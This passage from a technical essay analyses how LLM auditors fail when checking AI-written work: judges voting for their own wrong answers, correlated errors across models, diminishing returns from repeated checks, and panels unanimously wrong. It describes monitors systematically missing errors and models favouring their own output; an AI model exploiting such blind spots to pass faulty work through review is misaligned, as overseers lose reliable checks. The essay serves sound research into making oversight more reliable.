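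Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the zero in that comparison with an *evaluator-quality baseline*. They kept the question and the better answer, but swapped the judge's wrong answer for a wrong answer from another model. The judge then had nothing of its own to favour, while the question was as hard for it as before. The effect of seeing its own answer is

Pr(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − Pr(judge votes for another model's wrong answer).

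On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answer 54.1% of the time. This was 20.0 points higher than its rate for other models' wrong answers, which must therefore have been about 34%. Llama-3.2-3B voted for its own wrong answer 30.6% of the time, 5.1 points lower than its rate for other models' wrong answers.

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. Half of the experiments lost their statistical significance, and 44% showed no preference or a negative one. (The paper's abstract can be read as saying that 89.6% survived, but its introduction and conclusion attribute that share to the judges' uncertainty.)

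The 10.4% is an average over very different models. Qwen2.5-72B kept 37% of its measured self-preference in mathematics, 31% on general multiple-choice questions and 40% in programming. Many smaller models kept none. Larger models tended to show more self-preference above the baseline, which is a reason not to dismiss it for the much stronger models that now review code.

The most striking reversal came from the news summaries of Panickssery and her colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo voted for their own inferior summaries in 47% to 50% of cases, and for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. This weakens the recognition account on the task that made it prominent, but does not refute it, because the samples contained only 59 to 173 cases and another model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were better.

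The baseline is also imperfect, because one wrong answer can be worse than another. A judge may reject another model's answer for an obvious slip, in which case it is reasonable for the judge to prefer its own subtler error. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers that made the same mistake as the judge's, and again using only models of similar overall accuracy. Both checks agreed with the main result but were less precise.

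### Whether the objection reaches the odds ratios

Most of the objection does not apply to the odds ratios in *Verification Mirage*, because they already include a baseline. Jin and colleagues compare how often an auditor accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts other models' wrong answers. An auditor that guesses would accept both at the same rate and have an odds ratio of 1, so it would be a mistake to shrink the odds ratios by another 89.6%.

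Some of the objection remains, because the two groups of wrong answers come from different questions. The auditor's own wrong answers all come from questions its model failed, but some of the other models' wrong answers come from questions its model can answer, and it can easily reject those. For example, a model that correctly identifies the left lung in a scan will probably reject another model's answer of "right lung", but it has no wrong answer of its own to that question for comparison. Cases like this make the auditor look stricter with other models' answers than with its own.

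The question effects in the regression are meant to remove this difference. But each question-auditor effect rests on at most six verdicts, one for every model that got the question wrong, and the regression pulls estimates with so little data toward the average. Some of the effect of difficulty could therefore be attributed to the own-error term. A stricter analysis would follow Roytburg and colleagues and keep only questions that the auditor's model failed. The data should allow this, since on average 4.4 of the six models got each test question wrong. The odds ratios would probably fall, but by an unknown amount.

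Another possibility is that the auditor accepts its own wrong answers because it would give them again. An auditor that ignored style and authorship, answered the question itself and approved any answer that matched would approve all of its own answers, right or wrong. It would approve other models' right answers whenever it was right too, but their wrong answers only when they made the same mistake. It would therefore favour its own answers among both right and wrong ones, but more strongly among the wrong ones, which is the average pattern that Jin and colleagues found. In their separate test, a model that answered again without seeing its first answer usually repeated the error, which supports this explanation.

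One explanation is that the auditor accepts the worker's errors mostly because it makes the same errors itself, without favouring its own output. Roytburg and colleagues found that some preference for the model's own answer remained even when the competing answer had the same mistake, which suggests that shared errors aren't the whole explanation.

The right remedy for the shop depends on why the auditor accepted the error. If the auditor favoured the refund code for its familiar style, another program could rewrite the code with different names and layout before the audit. Rewriting would not help if the auditor also counts refund periods from the order date. That auditor might still catch a mistake it would not make itself, such as counting 30 working days.

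### How far the result extends to larger models

No equally direct test exists for the models that companies use to review code, but Song's review experiment gives some indication. For each pair of reviews, Song divided the number of findings in both by the number in either. Two fresh sessions of the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, while a fresh session and a review in the session that had produced the artifact shared 59.9%. Changing the context and withholding the request together therefore had no visible effect on which errors the model found. Reviews by models from different developers shared fewer findings (36.5% to 46.1%), but Song notes that overlap can also be lower when models find different numbers of errors.

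Larger models can be better auditors than the six small ones. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to recent mathematics competition problems. Expert annotators checked 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong. The same three models were then among the auditors. The published scores imply that GPT-5 caught at least 79% of the wrong steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about 44%. Each figure combines the model's own steps with those of the other two, so it measures how well the model catches natural errors, not how often it accepts its own.

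*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cites evidence that stronger models' mistakes are systematically harder to detect. Improving both the worker and the auditor therefore won't necessarily reduce the share of mistakes that gets through, although it may reduce the number of mistakes.

A developer might try to avoid the problem by choosing a model that applies its knowledge consistently, so that the second pass uses the same standard as the first. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for this consistency. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered its own version. In others, a model gave an example of a concept and later judged whether the example was valid.

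Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models' consistency with how often they reproduced clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after the study adjusted for their scores on ordinary tests. A comparison of ten models can't show that consistency causes mistakes, and the result comes from one clinical dataset. Still, a developer who selects an auditor because it agrees with the worker may be selecting for shared errors.

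## Why repeating the same audit stops helping

The shop could also audit the refund code several times and release it only if every audit accepts it. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) used this rule for International Mathematical Olympiad proofs. The same model wrote and checked each proof, and the system accepted a proof only if it passed all five checks. Huang and Yang believed that a few more runs would very likely catch a critical error the auditor had missed, but they did not measure this.

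Running the same audit again has a good chance of finding an error that the auditor missed through bad luck. But if the auditor reads the faulty step the same way the worker did, another run will probably miss the error too.

### If the checks were independent

Suppose half of a worker's 1,000 outputs are right, and the auditor accepts every right output but also 30% of the wrong ones. After one check, 500 right outputs and 150 wrong ones remain, so 76.9% of the accepted outputs are right. If each remaining error has a 30% chance of passing each later check, about 45 errors are left after two checks and about one after five.

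In general, let *p*₀ be the share of outputs that are right before the audit, α the chance that the auditor accepts a wrong output, and β the chance that it accepts a right one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an output is right after *k* acceptances are

*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) × (β/α)^*k*.

Each check therefore raises the logarithm of these odds by ln(β/α). In the example, this is about 1.2, and after ten checks 99.9994% of the released outputs would be right. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* takes this rule from earlier work by Aksu, who named it the Odds Law, and works out what happens when some errors are harder to catch than others.

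### When some errors are harder to catch

An auditor might catch a misspelled variable nearly every time but a misread requirement almost never. In an extreme case, it always catches 350 of the 500 wrong outputs and never catches the other 150. Its average false acceptance rate is still 30%, and the first check gives the same result as before, but further checks catch none of the remaining 150.

To cover the cases in between, the paper gives each error its own α. An error passes *k* checks with probability α^*k*, and averaging this over all errors gives E[α^*k*]. If the auditor never rejects a right output, the share of released outputs that are right is

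*r*ₖ = *p*₀ / (*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)·E[α^*k*]).

When α, the chance that an error passes one check, varies between errors, the average chance of passing *k* checks, E[α^*k*], is higher for two or more checks than it would be if the checks were independent. If one error has an α of 0.1 and another has an α of 0.5, their average of 0.3 gives a 9% chance of passing two checks, but the actual chances are 1% and 25%, or 13% on average.

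The paper measures this variation by the correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same wrong output. With a mean α of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.3, the chance that an error passes two checks is 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.153. The formula is the one given earlier for a worker and an auditor missing the same fault. For more than two checks, the chance also depends on how α is distributed. The paper assumes a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and obtains the reliabilities below. The counts follow from the same formula.

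| Checks passed | Errors left of 500, if independent | Reliability, if independent | Errors left of 500, if correlated | Reliability, if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.769 | 150 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.917 | 77 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.998 | 25 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.999994 | 9 | 0.982 |

The first check mostly removes errors that are easy to catch, so those left for the second are harder to catch. The auditor accepts 30% of the errors at the first check, 51% of those remaining at the second, 74% at the fifth and 86% at the tenth, even though its ability has not changed. The amount that passing a check adds to the log-odds that the output is correct therefore falls from 1.20 at the first check to 0.16 at the tenth.

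If the checks have a correlation of 0.3, a developer who measures only the first check and assumes independence will underestimate the share of released outputs that are wrong. The estimate will be too low by a factor of 20 after five checks and about 3,000 after ten. Going from five checks to ten cuts the remaining errors less than threefold, compared with about 400-fold if the checks were independent.

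### A ceiling on reliability

In the table, reliability still creeps toward 1, because every error has some chance of being caught. Now suppose that the auditor never catches a share *w* of the errors. However many checks the developer adds, E[α^*k*] cannot fall below *w*, so reliability cannot exceed

*p*₀ / (*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)·*w*).

With *p*₀ = 0.5 and *w* = 0.1, 50 wrong outputs in every 1,000 keep passing along with the 500 right ones, so reliability levels off at about 0.909. However many times this auditor repeats the check, it can multiply the odds of correctness by at most ten. Two independent checks that each missed 30% of errors would multiply them by about eleven.

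A better worker raises the ceiling because it makes fewer errors. If 90% of outputs are right before the audit, the ceiling is about 0.989, though a tenth of the errors still get through. If the refund mistake is one of those, a fifth audit helps the shop no more than the first.

### When extra checks do harm

Auditors also reject right outputs, and the all-must-accept rule gives them another opportunity to do so at every check. If β varies between right outputs as α does between wrong ones, reliability becomes

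*r*ₖ = *p*₀·E[β^*k*] / (*p*₀·E[β^*k*] + (1 − *p*₀)·E[α^*k*]).

The paper keeps the same errors as before and has the auditor accept 67% of correct outputs on average. Reliability rises from 0.690 after one check to 0.787 after five, then falls to 0.751 after ten and 0.623 after twenty. If the checks were independent, reliability would be 0.982 after five and almost 1 after twenty.

Another check helps only while the auditor accepts the remaining right outputs more often than the remaining wrong ones. At the fifth check in this example, it accepts 75.0% of the right outputs and 74.2% of the wrong ones. At the sixth, it accepts 76.5% and 77.7%, so the check removes proportionally more right outputs than wrong ones. The remaining wrong outputs are still in the pool because they pass nearly every time, while few right outputs in this example are plainly right enough to do the same. Even before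 the sixth check, the rule discards most of the right outputs, since only about 91 of the 500 pass the first five checks.

If every new attempt comes from the same mix of right and wrong outputs, the first attempt to pass all the checks is right with probability *r*ₖ. Retrying therefore replaces the outputs lost to false rejections without restoring reliability. The paper's suggestion that false rejections only add time if the worker can try again after each one doesn't follow from its formula.

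How soon the harm begins depends on the auditor. The small models that Jin and colleagues tested on medical images erred mainly by accepting wrong answers. After statistical adjustment, their odds of giving a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer being checked was wrong than when it was right.

### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

A developer can estimate ρ by collecting the worker's own wrong outputs, identified with verified answers, and having the auditor judge each one only twice. The auditor must run with some randomness, or the second verdict will repeat the first.

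Suppose the auditor reviews 200 such errors twice. It accepts in 120 of the 400 verdicts, a rate of 0.30, and accepts 31 of the errors both times, a share of 0.155. Then

ρ = (0.155 − 0.30²) / (0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.31.

If the verdicts had been independent, both audits would have missed about 18 errors. The paper recommends adding checks when ρ is small, because they are then a cheap way to improve reliability, and spending the money on a different kind of auditor or on other evidence when ρ is large.

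In a simulation with 4,000 errors and a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.274. In another simulation, eight verdicts per error were enough to predict a reliability of 0.954 after five checks, against a true value of 0.953. The ceiling is much harder to estimate. An auditor that always accepts a tenth of the errors has a ceiling of 0.909, while one that accepts the same tenth 97% of the time has none. It was hardly possible to tell these two auditors apart with five verdicts per error, but it was possible with fifty. The difference matters little to someone planning only five checks, because an error accepted 97% of the time passes all five 86% of the time.

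These tests show only that the method recovers the numbers put into a simulation. Real auditors may not follow the same curve, and the means and correlations in the examples are illustrative. When the paper appeared in July 2026, its author knew of no measurement of this correlation on a real worker and auditor. The paper cites Tsui's 64.5% as evidence that blind spots are large, but it misreads the figure as the share of errors that were overlooked, as described earlier.

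The theory also assumes that verdicts are *exchangeable*. For any given error, each check has the same chance of accepting it, and one verdict does not influence the next. This assumption fits repeated runs of one auditor with one prompt well, but not auditors that read one another's verdicts or a mixture of different models. With a mixture, according to the paper, each error would need several values of α.

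### Repeated checks on real proofs

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the all-must-accept rule with a majority vote over the same auditor's verdicts on real proofs. The majority vote made almost no difference, but rejecting a proof whenever any check found a flaw gave steady gains as the number of checks rose. One would expect this if an auditor usually misses a hard error but occasionally finds it, since a single finding is outvoted under majority rule but is enough to reject the proof under the stricter one. At least some of the errors that pass a first audit therefore pass by chance, as Huang and Yang supposed.

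The best method tested audited the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, instead of repeating the same check. This took up to seven checks. On 300 Olympiad-level proofs, GPT-5-mini caught 84% of the wrong proofs with this method, up from about 68% with a single check, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 86%.

Part of that fall came from mistakes in the human grading. The researchers examined 20 proofs that the graders had marked correct but GPT-5-mini had rejected. Ten contained a critical error, six had minor faults, and the complaints about the other four were baseless. For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 complaints were baseless. Extra checks are therefore more likely to reject good work when the auditor is weak.

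Gemini 3 Pro Preview then wrote and revised proofs for the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad. Without an auditor it scored 13 of 42 points. Twelve identical checks per proof raised the score to 17, and the method that divides the proof raised it to 22 while using about a quarter fewer tokens. Six problems are too few to establish the size of the advantage, but the result is consistent with the larger test.

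### When a model's samples agree on a wrong answer

A model can solve a problem several times and take the most common answer instead of reviewing one answer repeatedly. Researchers call this *self-consistency*, and many developers treat agreement between the answers as a sign that the most common one is right.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested majority voting on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, drawing 64 samples per question from two small models. Compared with a single sample, the majority vote lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. For example, if a model picks the right option 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 45% of the time, a large vote will nearly always choose that wrong option. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3%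 to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a minority of questions.

Agreement among a model's samples was a poor guide to whether the majority answer was right. On the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, which was barely above guessing and lower than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna could not explain this last result.

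Larger models show the problem too. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed public data in which GPT-4.1 answered the same set of science questions in batches of 50 samples. In the 227 batches where all 50 samples agreed, the answer was right 59% of the time, against 47% for a single sample. Unanimous answers were therefore more reliable, but about four in ten were still wrong. The data came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts, and the settings were not recorded, so the exact percentage may not apply to other uses of the model. In a different test on questions about what a video implies, a majority vote over three Gemini runs scored 77.4, against 78.5 for one ordinary call. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) attributes the loss to misreadings that recurred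 in at least two of the three runs.

Samples can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. For each question, Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly a model favoured each wrong answer, then simulated independent samples with those preferences. For five open models sampled under one fixed prompt, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement in wrong batches. For GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on the science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics, where differences between the 53 people's prompts may account for the rest. The result for the open models matches the assumption behind *r*ₖ that, for a given error, separate runs are independent but have the same chance of missing it. The result concerns answers rather than audit verdicts, so it supports the theory only by analogy.

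Reasoning at length before answering makes a model's errors rarer but more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights, and drew eight answers to each question. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model matched was 0.30 without reasoning and 0.49 with it. The chance rose in all ten comparisons across five sets of questions and both models. When Althoubi kept only the questions that the model often got wrong in both modes, it still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

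The models also made far fewer errors with reasoning on. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, so voting was about as useful as before relative to the room left for improvement. Disagreement between samples is least useful as a warning when the model repeats the same wrong answer. Althoubi cites a 2025 study in which Tan and colleagues examined questions where all fifteen samples gave the same wrong answer. A detector that looks for disagreement had an AUROC of 0.46 on those errors, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.88 on errors that varied from sample to sample.

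## What a different model adds

The shop could send the refund code to another developer's model. That model's weights come from different data and training methods, so they may contain information that the worker's weights lack. The other model also did not write the code, which rules out the problem Jin and colleagues measured, where a model accepts its own errors.

A different model may share the worker's errors, because developers train their models on much of the same public text, and some also train on the output of other developers' models. If most online examples count a return period from the purchase, both models may have learned to do the same. The other model may also be less capable than the worker and miss errors that a fresh session of the worker's own model would catch. If the worker revises its code on a weak auditor's advice, the audit may spoil more answers than it fixes.

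### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards that use multiple-choice questions, HuggingFace with 349 models and Helm with 71. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right.

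When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

An auditor that works out its own answer and approves any answer that matches will miss an error when both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose the worker gets 100 questions wrong and the auditor also gets 50 of those wrong. If their wrong answers match on 60% of those 50, the auditor approves 30 of the worker's errors. It would approve about 17 if it picked its wrong answers at random.

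Random picking is a weak baseline for agreement, because writers of multiple-choice questions choose wrong options that match common mistakes. Two models with nothing in common could still pick the same wrong option, so the figures don't show how much of the agreement comes from shared training, though the auditor approves the error in either case.

Kim and colleagues also looked for features that predict how often two models agree when both are wrong. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 percentage points of agreement, while the regression predicts about 13.5 points more if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, a common company added 6.6 points, a common architecture added 7.6, and the same rise in accuracy added about 5. Choosing a model from another developer therefore helps, but it may help less when both models are strong.

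Models from different developers can also make the same errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, and define it as

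κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option when each chooses according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and every question has *m* options, chance agreement is

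*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*m* − 1).

Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28, where 0 means that they agree no more than unrelated models would. Two models that are each right on 60% would agree on only 41.3% by chance, so the same 75% agreement gives a κ of 0.57.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the judged model's accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% compared with 51%).

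The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to models from other developers in its group. Similarity (κ) was higher in the more accurate groups. Question difficulty explained little of this, since similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. The comparison used multiple-choice questions and can't establish a cause, but it is consistent with the accuracy effect in Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data.

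Newer models still make correlated errors. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured an average correlation of 0.47 between the errors of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Four models are too few to show whether errors are still becoming more similar as models grow more capable, a trend Goel and colleagues found across 130 models.

### Verifier gain within and across families

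An outside auditor may catch more errors than the worker's own model would, although correlated errors limit what it can catch. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics and science questions. They compared how well models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families.

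They scored each kind of check by verifier gain, the amount by which the audit raises the share of right answers. If the worker is right with probability *a*, and the auditor accepts right answers at rate *T* and wrong ones at rate *F*, then

gain = *aT* / (*aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*) − *a*.

If a worker is right 60% of the time and an auditor accepts 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, the accepted answers are about 10 percentage points more accurate than the worker's answers overall. If the auditor accepts only 30% of the wrong answers, the gain is about 23 points.

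Lu and colleagues tested whether the formula predicts real improvement on all 144 pairings of 12 models. In each pairing, the worker could retry up to ten times until the auditor accepted an answer. The measured improvements closely tracked the predicted gains.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own output, somewhat larger when they checked other models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. A model that was better at solving problems was also more likely to accept wrong answers from itself and other models in its family, but slightly less likely to accept them from models in other families.

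One explanation is that strong reasoning models have already checked their answers once, so a second check by the same model finds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. Training Qwen3 to reason raised its accuracy by 35.4% on average, but the training reduced the gain from checking its own work and increased the gain from checking the work of other model families.

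Similarity mattered even between families. Lu and colleagues measured the probability the auditor assigned to the worker's text, adjusted for how predictable the text was to models in general. When this probability was higher, the auditor accepted more wrong answers. Across families, the regression slope was +0.459 for false acceptance and −0.183 for verifier gain. Within families, the slopes were +0.238 and +0.043, so the extra false acceptances were not accompanied by a lower gain. A measure of how similar the solutions were in meaning showed the same pattern. This fits the familiarity account of self-preference, in which a judge favours text that resembles its own writing.

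Part of the advantage of auditing across families may come from the workers. A worker that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, while one that is right half the time can gain up to 50. When a strong model such as Qwen3 checks other families, many of the workers are weaker, and their errors may also be easier to spot. The regression by Jin and colleagues separated the effect of the worker from the effect of its relationship to the auditor, but a comparison of average gains does not.

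The definition of a family, by contrast, probably makes the benefit of an unrelated auditor look smaller, because some pairs described as cross-family have a common ancestor. Lu and colleagues' "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained further on DeepSeek's output, yet they count as a different family from Qwen. The versions of Llama3 before and after its final training also count as different families.

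The benefit also depends on the task. Gains were larger for logic and mathematics than for factual questions. An auditor can check a finished Sudoku against the rules without being able to solve the puzzle, but it can check a chemical fact only if it knows the fact. Another developer's model can catch a factual error if its training happened to cover a fact that the worker's training missed.

### An outside auditor on code and documents

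In October 2026, Song reported a comparison of auditors on longer work. He reused the 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors from his earlier trial, all produced with Claude Opus 4.6, and added reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each outside model reviewed every artifact with and without the original request. These six conditions and the four earlier ones, each with three runs per artifact, gave 900 sessions. Song excluded 14 failed calls and the 30 sessions of uncertain origin.

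| Auditor | Original request | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | shown | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | withheld | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | withheld | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | withheld | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude, old session | in the conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | withheld | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
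| Gemini 2.5 Pro | shown | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | shown | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | shown | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude, old session, second review | in the conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The best outside auditor, GPT-5.4, had an F1 of 32.3%, against 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session without the request. The difference was not significant, though with 30 artifacts this doesn't show that the two are equally good. GPT-5.4 found more of the planted errors but also raised more complaints that matched none of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work with or without the request, so being a different model evidently didn't make up for lower ability.

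#### Combining two reviews

Two auditors with similar scores can still be worth combining if they find different errors. In the first run of each condition, Claude's fresh session matched 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4, also without the request, matched 64. Only 35 errors were in both sets, so the two reviews together matched 85 (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two fresh sessions of Claude. The difference of 14 percentage points was significant (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0).

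However, GPT-5.4 matched 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Claude sessions combined, so the mixed pair may have done better because it included a better auditor. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 are a fairer comparison. On the 29 artifacts for which Song had both, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76. The 4.1-percentage-point difference was not significant (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3), so the experiment can't show whether the benefit came from using a different model or a more capable one.

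The result also varied between runs. Claude's three fresh-session runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the best of them. Depending on which runs were paired, mixed pairs matched 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude sessions matched 30.0% to 42.7%.

The two models tended to miss the same errors. Together they found 85, but would have found about 96 if their misses had been unrelated. Both missed 65, and the correlation between their misses was about 0.31. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third auditor raised the total only to 87.

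Song looked for the same benefit in published data from another benchmark, in which models checked 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B. Pairing a same-model check with one by Claude 3 Opus raised the share of wrong answers caught by only 0.5 points over two same-model checks, and the difference was not significant. This doesn't support his main result, but the models and the task were too different for it to refute that result.

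#### Code and documents

The ranking of the auditors depended on the material. On code, Claude in a fresh session had the highest F1 of any condition without significance testing, 40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. On technical tutorials, Claude scored 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% with the request and 40.7% without it. On the tutorials, all six conditions with an outside model beat all four with Claude.

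Claude led on code because it made fewer unmatched complaints. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the planted errors in code (40.0% against 36.7%), but its precision was lower (35.6% against 46.9%). Some of its unmatched complaints may have been about real faults that nobody planted. A developer who cares mostly about missed errors therefore has no clear reason to prefer Claude to audit its own code. Each category contains only ten artifacts, and Song did not test the reversal for significance.

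GPT-5.4's advantage also varied by type of error. It found 58% of factual errors, compared with 48% for Claude in a fresh session, and 53% of inconsistencies, compared with 37%. Changing the model made little difference for missing functionality, where GPT-5.4 found only 21% of errors and Claude 19%.

#### Withholding the request

Hiding the original request raised F1 by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it by 0.2 points for GPT-5.4. If failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing, F1 rose for all three models, by 0.9, 2.2 and 0.9 points respectively. Song suggests that an auditor without the request has to judge the artifact on its own merits instead of ticking off requirements. He did not test these differences for significance, so they are weak evidence for that explanation.

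The planted errors also limit what this comparison can show. A factual mistake or a contradiction in a tutorial is usually visible in the text. The refund code shows no sign of its error, because it counts 30 days consistently and passes all its tests. An auditor from any developer needs to see the words "of delivery" to know the code is wrong.

#### False alarms from the auditor's own gaps

An outside auditor can also be wrong where the worker was right. Song classified 187 of the outside models' 1,995 unmatched complaints, or 9.4%, as products of the auditor's own training. In 136 of these, the auditor claimed that a feature or tool did not exist, often one specific to the worker's developer. A model that had never encountered a new software library might also report a correct reference to it as invented. Song sorted the complaints by keyword and did not check the classification by hand,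 so the share is approximate.

#### How far to trust the comparison

Song, the only author, used a program to match complaints to errors, and nobody audited the matches. A complaint could count as finding an error just because it named the same line, even if it described a different fault. If one model cites line numbers more often than another, the program may overstate how many errors that model found.

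The outside models also differed in more than their developer. GPT-5.4 was newer than the two Gemini models, and it ran inside a coding agent that could read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's complaints mentions the answer file, but it may still have had access to it. A cleaner experiment would have Claude and GPT-5.4 each produce artifacts and review both sets, so that each serves as both insider and outsider.

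### Errors that a whole panel shares

If one outside model helps, a developer might ask several and trust an answer they all agree on. In the jury that Liu tested, each model solves a problem without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer becomes the jury's answer. The jurors' agreement serves the same purpose as an audit, though they don't check the worker's answer directly.

On 30 competition mathematics problems, the majority answer from four models, each answering once, was right 70.0% of the time. The most common of 32 answers from Qwen3-235B alone was right 43.3% of the time. Liu attributes the difference to less correlated errors. Averaged over five sets of problems, the correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different developers.

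Most of the reduction in correlation therefore came from using a different model, and only a little from using one from a different developer. The benefit also varied between question sets. On those 30 problems, Liu found that panels of distinct models gained 12.5 to 16.7 points over repeated samples from single models of the same average accuracy. On a second set of 30 and on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points. The models there were closer in strength, and Liu suggests that they differed too little for a panel to add much. This would be expected if the trend reported by Goel and colleagues had continued, though two sets of questions are weak evidence for it.

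A jury fails completely when all its members agree on the same wrong answer, because nothing then signals a problem. Liu models the probability of this as

Pr(all *M* agree on one wrong answer) = *s*^*M* × Pr(all *M* are wrong),

where *s* is the chance that a wrong juror gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others. If all four jurors are wrong on 10% of questions and *s* is 0.7, they agree on the wrong answer on about 2.4% of questions. The second factor follows the same rule as the chance that an error passes repeated checks, with different models in place of repeated runs.

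On GPQA, the four models were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 questions. Liu inspected all six and found that two were right answers that the grading program had failed to recognize, such as "1, 2, and 4" where the key had "1, 2, 4". In the other four, the models had made the same mistake:

- They gave a chemical energy per mole where the key gave it per gram.
- They linked an absorption line to the hydrogen line that astronomers most often associate with such signals, but the key named a different source.
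- They set up a particle accelerator problem in the same wrong way and all arrived at 2,500 revolutions, not 3,536.
- They identified the right molecule but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

The refund mistake could easily belong on this list.

The six unanimous answers counted as wrong make up only 3% of the 198 questions, but a much larger share of the unanimous answers. Liu reports that unanimous answers were right 76.9% of the time, which implies that the panel agreed on only 26 questions. Someone who released every unanimous answer would therefore have released a wrong one about 23% of the time (6 of 26), or 15% (4 of 26) if the two grading mistakes count as right.

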